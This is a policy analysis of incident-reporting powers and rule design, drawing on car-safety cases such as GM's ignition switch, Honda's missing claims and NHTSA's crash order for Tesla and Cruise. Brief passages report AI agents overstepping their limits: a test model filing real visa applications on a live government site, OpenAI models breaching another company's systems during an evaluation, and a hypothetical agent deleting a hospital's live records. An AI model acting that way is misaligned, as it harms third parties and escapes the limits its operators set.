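# Regulatory Powers to Compel Incident Data from AI Developers, and How Firms Respond

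## Powers to compel safety data, and what a reporting rule must specify

Incident data are records of when a product caused harm or escaped the limits set for it. Regulators of aircraft, medicines, cars and nuclear plants use them to find defects, order repairs and write better rules. The maker of a product usually sees this evidence first, and sometimes nobody else sees it. A carmaker receives the signals its cars transmit after a crash, a drug company takes calls from doctors, and an AI developer holds the logs of what its model did. Governments have therefore given regulators legal powers to make firms hand over such data. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act extend this practice to AI developers (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Many other governments have nothing comparable. Among the four areas of AI regulation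 covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), incident reporting most often lacks a rule, and 78 of the study's 105 entries on it are confirmed absences.

Handing over safety data can cost a firm a lot of money, because a report may set off a recall, give injured customers evidence for a lawsuit, or frighten away buyers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries and found that people and companies commonly give fear of liability and legal uncertainty as top reasons for not reporting. Firms that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records.

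Gaps in incident data do not always come from firms keeping quiet, and a rule that only punishes concealment does not address events a firm has missed. In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load it found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) describes how, in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a security evaluation. Developers then searched for similar incidents and found some at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

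### Five powers

Regulators get at a firm's safety data in five main ways.

- A standing reporting duty obliges a firm to report every event of a defined kind, unprompted. US carmakers, for instance, must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, about certain crashes involving automated driving.
- An information demand is a compulsory request to a named firm for documents, data or answers. Investigating a fatal crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, sent Google several subpoenas for a driver's internet phone records; NTSB had received no data by the time it published its report.
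- Inspection or audit means that officials, or auditors acting for them, go and look. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration can enter a drug factory and examine its records.
- Access for outside researchers lets people who work for neither the firm nor the regulator study the firm's data. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request data from the largest online platforms.
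- A duty to preserve records fixes what a firm must capture and keep. US rules list what a car's event data recorder, if it has one, must store from the seconds around a crash.

An information demand works best when an official already suspects something and knows roughly what to ask for. A standing duty to report doesn't depend on suspicion, but it yields only what fits its definition. Inspectors and researchers can come across problems that nobody defined in advance, but their work takes considerable staff and time.

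None of these powers works if the record does not exist. The US rule on event data recorders does not require them to log whether a car's partial automation was running. After two fatal crashes in 2024 involving Ford cars in hands-free mode, NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) concluded that without a federal recording requirement, such information would remain inconsistent and inaccessible to police, investigators, regulators and carmakers. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from an AI governance research group, asks lawmakers to specify what data frontier developers must preserve. For an AI agent, the useful records include what users asked, what the agent did, and how its task or permissions changed. Keeping these records raises a privacy problem that crash recorders mostly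 avoid, because the logs contain users' own material.

### The parts of a reporting rule

After the visa episode, a White House task force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This demand falls short of a rule because it doesn't specify what counts as an incident, when "immediately" starts, what the developer has to disclose, or what happens if the developer fails to do so. Days later, Hoefer reports, the task force put an official in charge of designing a process. NHTSA's crash order, in force since 2021 and last amended in 2025, is a useful model because it contains most of the parts a reporting rule needs. The agency issued it under a federal vehicle safety statute, which the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* cites at the top.

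A reporting rule must specify who has to report. NHTSA lists the manufacturers and operators by name, so no firm can dispute whether it is covered. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that mandatory duties usually fall on businesses, while users may report voluntarily. Choosing which businesses to cover is harder with AI, because the evidence of a problem may be held by a cloud provider or by a company that built its product on someone else's model.

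The reporting trigger is the legal test for whether an event must be reported. For partial automation, where the driver must keep watching the road, NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a report when the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. These conditions can all be checked. Vaguer tests are easier to evade. Wei and Heim cite research on earlier NHTSA investigations in which carmakers denied that defects existed or that they concerned safety, and one later recalled its vehicles for the problem the agency had identified. Precise tests can also leave loopholes. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies then did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints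 about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

A reporting rule must specify how long a firm has to report and when that period starts, though debate tends to focus on the length. The EU AI Act allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes a range from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on severity. NHTSA allows five days for the most severe crashes, but that period starts only when the firm receives notice of the crash, so a firm that never receives notice has no deadline. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports identifies this as a significant weakness in its *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. It wants any manufacturer with the technical means to monitor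 its cars to be required to find and report crashes.

Short deadlines limit what a report can contain. A firm that must report within days will not know the cause, so NHTSA accepts incomplete first reports and requires an update when new information arrives, but it does not require the firm to investigate further. The European Commission's template for AI incidents similarly leaves root causes to a final report. Even simple fields need definitions. The template has a field for an incident's end date, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

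A reporting rule must also specify who can read the reports. NHTSA publishes most of what it receives, but a firm can claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. The agency withholds the material until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but objects to redacted narratives, which are often where an outsider could learn how the crash happened.

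Finally, a regulator needs some way to check the reports, and a penalty for silence, lateness or falsehood. The weaker the check, the larger the penalty has to be. Let *C* be what a report costs the firm in recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, *F* the fine for silence, and *q* the chance that the truth comes out anyway. Silence then costs *q*(*C* + *F*) on average, and a firm that cares only about money will report when *F* is larger than *C*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The fine must exceed *C* if the truth comes out half the time, and nine times *C* if it comes out one time in ten. This ignores conscience and the personal liability of managers, but it suggests that a large fine does little without a decent check. Lateness and falsehood need their own penalties, since a firm that risks a fine only for silence can file a report that is late or too thin to act on.

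### One event under different rules

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to clear old test entries from a database, and on 1 March the agent deletes the live appointment list instead. Staff restore it from a backup that evening, and no patient is harmed.

Suppose an AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment list and the hospital restores it from a backup. If the trigger is death or serious injury, the developer has nothing to report. Nor does it if the trigger is serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, because the backup made the damage reversible. If the trigger covers near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, the deletion is probably reportable, because losing the list could easily have delayed someone's treatment. If the trigger is an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that defeat its operator's limits, whether the deletion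 is reportable depends on what the hospital had forbidden, regardless of the risk to patients.

Suppose the trigger is changed to include near misses, and the developer has fifteen days to report. Its monitoring software flags the deletion on 3 March, but nobody opens the alert. The hospital complains on 20 March. Engineers confirm on 2 April that the agent was responsible, and the developer files its report on 10 April.

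| The clock starts at | Deadline | The report of 10 April is |
|---|---|---|
| the event (1 March) | 16 March | 25 days late |
| the automated alert (3 March) | 18 March | 23 days late |
| the complaint (20 March) | 4 April | 6 days late |
| the engineers' confirmation (2 April) | 17 April | on time |

If the hospital had never complained and no one had opened the alert, the developer would have owed no report under a rule whose reporting deadline runs from confirmation.

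In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's reporting threshold, while OpenAI notified EU authorities of it, according to GovAI.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Once reports come in, people compare firms by counting them. The number of reports a firm files is roughly a product of three things:

reports = true incident rate × exposure × completeness

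Exposure is how much people use the product, in miles driven, doses taken or tasks run. Completeness is the share of reportable events that the firm reported. A regulator usually knows only the number of reported events. NHTSA cannot turn its crash counts into rates because manufacturers hold the figures on vehicles deployed and miles travelled, and the agency does not receive them. IIHS, a research institute funded by US car insurers, asked the agency in 2026 to require standardised mileage reports.

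Exposure data such as mileage would not be enough on its own to compare firms' safety. Two firms could each have agents that run ten million tasks and cause 100 reportable incidents. If one firm monitors closely and reports 90 of them, while the other waits for complaints and reports 15, the first will appear six times worse even though both are equally safe. This is detection bias, a difference in the figures caused by how hard each firm looks for incidents.

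The crash data suggest that many crashes go unreported because manufacturers never learn of them. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers. Ford reported 35, and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Partial automation is also common outside Tesla. A study that did not include Tesla, but covered manufacturers accounting for 80% of US passenger vehicles, found that 54% of cars from the 2023 model year had the necessary equipment. NTSB accepts that some systems may perform worse than others, but thinks the gap is too wide for that alone to explain it. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data the cars sent back. Ford's cars did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed, and Ford learned of one of the two fatal 2024 crashes from an online forum post nearly two weeks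 later. It learned of the other after a month, when investigators called. NTSB concluded that where manufacturers lack a way to learn of crashes, the completeness of the data "cannot be assured". A reporting deadline that starts only when a firm learns of a crash makes this worse, because the firm can comply fully and still leave out most of its crashes.

AI developers have better telemetry than most carmakers, at least for models that run on their own servers, but automated monitoring misses incidents there too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They also ask what counts as one incident when the same failure recurs, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with car crashes. For example, a register could record Anthropic's visa applications as one event or as twenty.

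Estimating the completeness of incident reports requires a second list of the same kind of events from another source. If hospitals know of 100 injuries and the manufacturer's reports include 60 of them, the manufacturer's completeness is around 60%, or lower if the same conspicuous cases tend to appear on both lists. One study that Wei and Heim cite put reporting of wildlife strikes on US commercial aircraft at 91%, in a system that draws on at least ten sources besides the main one. For AI, the closest equivalent to a second list is the public incident databases that volunteers compile largely from press reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* recommends that governments support these databases as a cross-check on industry reports. They will be of little help with incidents that never leave a developer's test environment.

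### Accountability and learning

A regulator may want incident reports to hold firms responsible for harm, or to help everyone learn how to prevent the next incident. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both goals, because the two tend to require opposite designs. People who fear a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. Their framework describes any reporting system by seven choices. The car industry was not among the nine industries they studied, but NHTSA's crash order fits the framework.

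| Dimension | Options | NHTSA's crash order |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Mainly accountability: are manufacturers meeting their legal duties on defects? |
| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies or governments; to a company, an independent database, a regulator or another public body | Named companies, to their regulator |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | Safety |
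| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard; hazardous situation; near miss; harm event | Harm events |
| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Mandatory |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open; confidential; anonymous | Open: the public data name the company |
| What follows a report | Sharing with trusted parties; publication; audit; regulatory action | Publication, investigation and possibly a recall |

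A system built for learning would differ in almost every row of the table. One example is the confidential scheme through which American pilots report close calls to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. Proposals for AI incident reporting often do not address these choices. Wei and Heim examined 30 papers on the subject and found that 18 did not discuss whether reporting should be mandatory, and only three covered all seven dimensions.

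Some evidence supports compulsion. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because firms took more care. Voluntary reporting in health care, by contrast, missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare, according to Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024). They propose running mandatory, voluntary and public reporting side by side. Wei and Heim likewise suggest that a government with both goals may need separate systems.

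The crash order is designed for accountability, which limits what other firms can learn from its reports. A manufacturer files within days, before it knows the cause, and has no duty to investigate further. That is enough for an agency deciding which crashes to look into. But an engineer at a rival firm who wants to know why the car failed to brake may find that the manufacturer has claimed confidentiality over the report's narrative.

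## General Motors and Honda: vehicle defects and unreported deaths

NHTSA's crash order applies only to cars with automated driving features. A much broader reporting duty, which arose from a scandal over tyres, has covered carmakers since 2003. In August 2000 Firestone recalled millions of tyres, most on Ford Explorers, because the tread could peel off at speed and the vehicle could then roll over. Ford had already replaced similar tyres in Saudi Arabia and Venezuela without telling NHTSA, and Firestone held injury and damage claims that the agency had not seen. No rule required either company to report this. Congress passed the Transportation Recall Enhancement, Accountability, and Documentation (TREAD) Act about two months after the recall.

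The Act led to early warning reporting. Every quarter, a large carmaker must send NHTSA counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and dealer reports. The carmaker sorts them under 24 broad codes, such as seats or airbags, and NHTSA cannot trace a count to a particular car without asking for more information. For deaths and injuries, the carmaker must list each claim separately, with the vehicle, the date and the components that allegedly contributed. It must also send copies of field reports from outside its dealerships, which describe individual faults. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2015) reported in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* that NHTSA's staff considered these field reports the most valuable part of the early warning data.

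Carmakers have a separate duty to report known defects. A manufacturer that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it is related to safety must notify NHTSA within five working days. The five days therefore start only when the manufacturer itself makes that decision, which took General Motors (GM) about ten years.

### GM's ignition switch

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other GM cars turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it took so long to recall the cars. Valukas (2014) told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that GM's engineers knew about the stalling from the start of production but did not consider it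 a safety issue. They thought a driver could steer a stalled car to the side of the road, according to a passage of his report quoted by the Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group. They did not realise that the airbags would fail too. According to another passage, quoted by GM Authority (2014), staff saw the switch as a matter of "customer convenience", so committees debated whether each possible fix was worth its cost.

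GM's choice of words also hid the danger from outsiders. In February 2005 GM warned dealers that the fault could cause a "stall", as an extract published by the Center for Auto Safety (2016) shows. A draft of a later service bulletin also used the word, but the version GM sent to dealers and NHTSA that December did not. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) quotes Valukas's explanation that "stall" was a "hot" word at GM because it might suggest the company should recall the car.

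By January 2008 GM was teaching staff this caution. A training presentation attached to NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) with GM lists words to avoid, including "defect", "dangerous", "problem", "safety", "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus". Staff were to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design". Some of the advice was sensible, such as writing that the wipers ran for a few seconds and then quit for several minutes instead of calling the fault "scary". But a manufacturer's duty to notify NHTSA depends on deciding that a defect exists and concerns safety, and engineers who avoid both words will find it harder to raise that decision with anyone. The training cannot explain the original mistake, which GM's engineers made in 2004 and 2005.

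GM's investigation then stalled for years, partly because the engineer who had approved the weak switch strengthened it in 2006 without changing its part number. Investigators could not explain why crash data differed so much before and after the 2008 model year. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took old and new switches apart and found the difference. GM took another ten months to order a recall, which began in February 2014 and grew to 2.19 million US cars within two months.

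Ignorance explains only part of GM's delay. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, Friedman (2014), then NHTSA's acting head, said a supplier had told GM by 2009 that the airbags needed the key in the run position. He also quoted a September 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained how a driver's knee could move the key and disable the airbags. *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* records GM's later admission that it failed to disclose the defect from spring 2012 to about February 2014. A penalty for failing to report could have influenced GM's conduct in those two years, but it would have done much less in 2005, when the engineers sincerely believed they had nothing to report.

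GM acknowledged 15 deaths, but the fund it set up to compensate victims had accepted 114 death claims by June 2015. By that September, the count had reached 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, according to IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe*.

In May 2014 GM admitted missing the five-day deadline and agreed to pay $35 million, the legal maximum for a related series of violations. The law allowed up to $7,000 per car, or $15.3 billion for 2.19 million cars, but the cap reduced this to about $16 per car.

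A $35 million fine gives a firm little reason to report a defect unless it expects to be found out. GM's training presentation includes cost estimates for two small recalls to fix headliner trim, at about $30 and $73 per car. At those rates, recalling 2.19 million cars would cost between $65 million and $160 million, before any lawsuits. If a discovered defect meant paying for the recall as well as the fine, GM would have expected to save money by reporting only if it put the chance of discovery above 65% at the lower recall cost or 82% at the higher one. These figures are rough, because replacing an ignition switch is a different job from padding a headliner.

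NHTSA also fined GM $7,000 a day for failing to answer an information demand in full by its deadline of 3 April 2014. The fine accrued until GM handed over Valukas's report, which was due by 30 June, so waiting until the last day would have cost GM $616,000.

In September 2015 the Justice Department (2015) announced that GM would forfeit a larger sum, $900 million, and accept an independent monitor under a deferred prosecution agreement. Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and a scheme to conceal the defect from NHTSA. PBS reported that they could drop the charges after three years.

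### Honda's missing claims

GM sent NHTSA about 2,000 death and injury reports on the cars it later recalled. Honda, by contrast, left 1,729 death and injury claims out of its early warning reports between July 2003 and June 2014 and reported 1,114, according to the Americus Times-Recorder's *U.S. regulators hit Honda with record fine of $70 million*. Honda therefore reported only about 39% of the claims in its own files.

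One of the three reasons Honda gave was a blank field in a database. The rules require reports only of written claims and notices, so Honda's program selected cases with a date in the field "written claim received". According to Klein (2014), *Report on Audit of Certain Aspects of TREAD Act Reporting*, an audit that Honda commissioned from a law firm, when a customer phoned about an injury, an assistant would open a case with no written date. If a letter arrived later, nobody went back to fill in the field. The assistants did not know that the program ignored cases where it was blank, and this was not in the manual.

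Honda's program also mishandled some component codes. It had to convert Honda's hundreds of internal codes into NHTSA's much shorter list. It converted "lack of anti-lock brakes" correctly but assigned no NHTSA code to the general heading "brakes". If an assistant chose only the heading, the program left the case out of the report. The blank dates and faulty codes accounted for 431 missing claims.

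Honda did not report the other 1,298 because of how it interpreted the word "received." Carmakers must report a written "notice received by a manufacturer" that blames a death or injury on a possible defect. Honda decided that it had not "received" a document it had obtained itself. When a customer reported a crash by phone and Honda's investigator then obtained the police report, Honda did not count the police report as a notice, even if it described an airbag that had failed to open.

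Honda's fact sheet describes the omissions as "inadvertent data entry and computer programming errors", although it also lists the narrow interpretation among the causes. Honda chose that interpretation, which accounted for three-quarters of the missing claims. In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of December 2014, Honda conceded that the interpretation was wrong. The figure of 1,298 may be somewhat too high, because Klein's reviewers counted any file they were unsure about.

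Klein concluded that Honda had not deliberately hidden a particular defect. The same blank dates appeared in files on pressure washers and outboard motors, which the reporting rules don't cover, and the missing car claims were spread across models roughly in line with sales. Although Honda was paying Klein, this is decent evidence about how the errors began, but it does not explain why they lasted so long.

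A Honda employee noticed a problem with the date field in 2011, but nobody followed it up. Around the turn of the year, NHTSA staff compared Honda's early warning reports with a separate list the company had sent of injuries from ruptured airbag inflators made by its supplier Takata. They could not find some of the injuries in the reports and telephoned Honda to ask why. In its reply to a later information demand, Honda (2014) acknowledged that it had agreed to investigate and report back but never did. It told its assistants to start entering written dates and retrieved just over 100 old files, but it did not commission an audit until September 2014, when the Takata recalls were national news. Honda admits in its fact sheet that it "lacked the urgency needed".

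Eight of the 1,729 claims involved ruptured Takata inflators, and NHTSA already knew of all eight from other sources. Clarence Ditlow of the Center for Auto Safety was more worried about the other claims, and asked in the Daily Herald's *Honda fined $70 million for not reporting death, injury complaints* how many other deadly defects might be hidden in them. Klein's review found no single common cause, but it looked for patterns in only 396 of the files.

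NHTSA announced a $70 million fine against Honda in January 2015. WVPE, a public radio station, reported that the agency had got around its $35 million limit by fining the company twice.

| Part of the penalty | Amount | Per missing death or injury claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unreported deaths and injuries | $35 million | $20,243 |
| Unreported warranty claims and customer campaigns | $35 million | Not applicable |

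Half of Honda's $70 million penalty was for failing to report 1,729 death and injury claims, which works out to $20,243 per claim. The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting rule was $7,000 a day, so Honda paid less per claim than the maximum for three days' delay, though some of the claims were ten years late. Ferrari had paid $3.5 million in 2014 over failures that included three unreported deaths. Honda paid far less per claim because the cap on the total penalty did not rise with the number of missing claims.

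The settlement also required Honda to file the missing reports, write new procedures, and pay for two outside audits and publish them without claiming confidentiality. In the first audit, *TREAD Reporting Process Assessment*, the accounting firm Deloitte (2015) found that Honda had put most of the new procedures in place. But Honda had not compared its early warning database with an outside list of lawsuits, and some of its codes still might not match NHTSA's. Deloitte did not check whether the incident data were accurate.

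### What NHTSA did with the reports

The Office of Inspector General reported in June 2015 that NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records to check their early warning reports but had never used it. The head of the defects office told the auditors that he relied on the "honor system". Staff could also request the documents behind a carmaker's figures, but they did so only about four times a year between 2010 and 2014, down from 23 a year between 2006 and 2009. They blamed their workload. In 2004 they discovered that a large maker of recreational vehicles was not filing death and injury reports, but took no action for almost ten years.

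NHTSA did little to make the reports consistent. When carmakers asked which code to use, its analysts told them to decide for themselves. Some carmakers avoided the word "fire" in their field reports and used phrases such as "strange odor" so the incident would not count as a fire. GM's filings on the ignition switch show how reports of the same fault could be filed under different codes.

| What GM sent NHTSA | Code GM gave it |
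|---|---|
| March 2005: an employee's knee hits the key holder and a Cobalt stalls on a highway | Engine and engine cooling |
| February 2007: a service bulletin warns that the key can turn by accident | Steering |
| May 2007: an employee's knee repeatedly switches off a Pontiac Solstice | Electrical |
| Report on a fatal Cobalt crash, with a police finding that the switch had probably turned and disabled the airbags | None of the listed components |

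Better codes might not have helped much, because NHTSA's staff also missed evidence they already had. In 2007, two employees reviewed the file on the fatal crash, and neither noted the police officer's conclusion about the switch. That November, a panel considered a proposal to investigate airbag failures in the Cobalt and the Saturn Ion. A senior official had urged staff to "jump on" it, but the panel declined, partly because it attributed the failures to drivers not wearing seatbelts. It asked an employee to keep watching the issue, but that person left in 2008 and nobody took over. In 2012, GM began sending field reports in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Staff didn't notice until after the recall, and by then had read only one of 13 reports that may have concerned the switch.

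When NHTSA fined GM, the Department of Transportation said the agency had reviewed the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and 2010 and both times lacked the data to open an investigation. The audit makes this hard to accept. One NHTSA investigator found that the Cobalt drew airbag complaints at a rate similar to comparable cars, which was a reasonable argument against investigating. But the agency's 2011 analysis of 22 vehicles with possible airbag problems ranked the Cobalt second for injuries and fourth for fatal incidents.

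The defects office was also badly understaffed. One employee screened all incoming consumer complaints, about 330 a day in 2014, while spending half the day on other work. Its statistical tests had no baseline for what the figures would look like without a defect, so analysts could not distinguish signs of a defect from random variation. More complete reports from Honda would have gone into the same system.

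### Enforcement since 2015

NHTSA became much more willing to impose fines. According to the Department of Transportation (2015), it issued more than $126 million in civil penalties in 2014, more than it had collected in its entire previous history. In December 2015 it fined Fiat Chrysler $70 million for failures in early warning reporting that also went back to 2003. The same month, Congress raised the maximum penalty for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million. In November 2024 Ford agreed to a penalty of up to $165 million for recalling defective rear-view cameras too slowly and giving NHTSA incomplete recall information.

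There is less evidence that NHTSA got better at checking what carmakers sent. In the 2015 audit, the inspector general made 17 recommendations, including that NHTSA verify whether early warning reports were complete. In a follow-up to an older audit, the Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the defects office had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out. A later audit, summarised in Safe Home Alabama's *OIG Report on NHTSA Light Passenger Vehicle Recalls*, found that NHTSA did not verify how many recalled cars the manufacturers had repaired, although it had the authority to.

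The larger fines do not show that early warning reports have become more complete. NHTSA could check whether they have by routinely comparing the reports with an independent list, such as lawsuits against each carmaker. Its staff found the gap in Honda's reports by making such a comparison, but only because the Takata investigation had given them a second list.

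## Tesla, Cruise and the federal order on automated-driving crashes

Early warning reports, the quarterly filings that Honda got wrong, are of little use for judging automated driving. A carmaker need not report a death in them unless someone blames the vehicle, and they do not show which cars have automation. They also arrive too late for investigators to examine a crash while the evidence is fresh, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. In June 2021 the agency therefore issued Standing General Order 2021-01, the crash order described earlier, which separately requires companies to report crashes that happen while automation is in use. Tesla has since filed more than a hundred reports that NHTSA suspects were late, and Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, filed one that left out the worst part of a crash.

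### An order that needed no new law

NHTSA could order companies to report crashes without asking Congress for new powers, because section 30166 of title 49 of the US Code already allowed it to demand reports from anyone "by general or special order". The agency relies on the same section when it questions one company about one suspected defect. In 2021 it used the section to issue a single order requiring continuous reporting from a whole industry. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) reports that NHTSA served 108 companies on 29 June, including robotics, electronics, ride-hailing and software firms as well as carmakers. Each had to report the crashes it learned of from ten days after that date.

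NHTSA created this reporting duty quickly and can also withdraw it quickly. Each version of the order lasts three years. In early 2025, some observers expected the new administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but NHTSA relaxed it instead.

The order covers partial automation and automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions. These include prototypes that still carry a safety driver. Either kind of system counts as in use if it was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. Without this margin, the data would leave out systems that handed control back just before impact. In 2023 NHTSA added cases where the car rejected or abandoned an attempt to switch the automation on.

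A company's deadline runs from when it has "notice" of a crash. Under NHTSA's definition, notice includes information from any source and in any form, such as a lawsuit, a news story or a signal from the car, even if the company has not verified it. Honda's argument that it had not "received" police reports it had obtained itself would fail under this definition.

### What changed between 2021 and 2025

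NHTSA has revised the duties twice. The table compares the *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which kept the original duties, with the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and the third version, in force since June 2025.

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
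| A pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | If involved: 1 day, with an update on day 10 | If involved: 1 day, with an update on day 10 | If struck: 5 days |
| An airbag deploys, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | Automated driving systems: 5 days. Partial automation: no report |
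| Any other crash of an automated driving system | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, but not if the damage is $1,000 or less and another vehicle hit the car |
| Nothing to report that month | Company must confirm this | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Maximum fine per violation per day | $22,992 | $26,315 | $27,874 |
| Maximum for a related series | $115.0 million | $131.6 million | $139.4 million |

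In 2025, the third version of the order stopped requiring reports of two kinds of partial-automation crash: those in which a car had to be towed but no airbag deployed and nobody went to hospital, and those that involved a vulnerable road user who was not hit. Suppose a car on partial automation swerves around a pedestrian, hits a barrier and has to be towed, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital. Under the first two versions, the manufacturer had one day to report the crash because the pedestrian had influenced the driving. Under the third, it doesn't have to report the crash, even though the swerve could well reveal a software fault.

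Ending the monthly confirmations is a small loss too. A company that had to state every month that it had no crashes to report could not just forget to file, and a false statement would have been a clear violation. Now NHTSA cannot distinguish a company with no crashes from one whose reporting has broken down. Scrapping the confirmations and some other paperwork saved 5,639 hours a year across the industry, or about $700,000 at NHTSA's average labour cost of $126.29 an hour.

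NHTSA had better reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. To meet it, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, yet the agency often did not follow up for several days. NHTSA also found that most companies contacted it directly, outside the reporting system, as soon as they learned of a particularly noteworthy crash. Cruise did so in October 2023, but it gave officials a badly incomplete account in its calls.

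### The 2026 extension

In March 2026 NHTSA proposed to keep collecting the reports for another three years on the 2025 terms. It received fourteen comments, four of them from the same person. Most supported the extension and asked for changes. The agency made no changes and explained why in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

Consumer Reports backed the extension and cited its own January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions involving their self-driving vehicles. It also asked for a strong presumption that crash narratives are public, and for a rule requiring manufacturers to look for crashes. Ford's case shows why such a rule matters. Ford ran programmes that collected data from its cars to evaluate its hands-free system, but it had not designed them to meet the order's requirements, and they did not transmit crash data.

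Consumer Reports was worried about information that a manufacturer has arranged not to receive. NHTSA answered that its definition of notice already covers information from any source, not only from the cars' own transmissions. This is true but doesn't meet the objection, because the definition applies only to information that reaches the manufacturer.

The agency also refused to collect mileage. It said the order was meant to give early warning, not "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and that it could ask for mileage in a particular investigation. It decided against requiring reports of near misses because they would add to companies' work. That argument seems weak for mileage. NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes two hours, or about $250 of staff time, and that the whole system costs companies $2.4 million a year. If each of the 106 companies now on the list spent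 two hours a month reporting mileage, that would add around $320,000 a year. Some manufacturers of partial automation would have to estimate their mileage because their cars don't send back enough data, but even rough estimates would be better than none.

Several commenters wanted someone to verify the reports. NHTSA replied that verification would delay the reports, and that it already checks police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported. Delay is a fair objection to checking reports before companies file them, but it doesn't apply to auditing a sample afterwards.

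The order also depends on approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal agency's request for information unless it carries a valid approval number. The last three-year approval began on 6 March 2023, and NHTSA published its proposal to renew it on 4 March 2026. By May the agency was asking for a "reinstatement", which suggests that the approval had lapsed, although it still described the collection as "currently approved" in its supporting statement. A company facing a fine for failing to report a crash that spring would have good reason to check whether the approval was valid at the time. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a regulation, which would be harder to repeal.

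### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla (AQ25002) after noticing that the company had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes they described. Tesla had filed some of these reports in a single batch and others a few at a time. According to NHTSA's opening summary, Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

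NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla dated 25 September, lists 123 suspect reports. Many have consecutive numbers, as one would expect of reports filed together. For each report, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash and why it reported when it did. The answers matter because a gap between crash and report does not prove a violation. If Tesla did not know about a crash for six months, then reported it within the one or five days the order allowed for that kind of crash, it met the deadline.

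NHTSA also asked for a history of every outage that might have affected reporting since August 2021, including failures in the software that searches Tesla's crash data. Early information suggested that faulty communication modules in some cars were part of the problem. Tesla had since realised that some data sources were not picking up crashes as intended, and had begun to review the older data.

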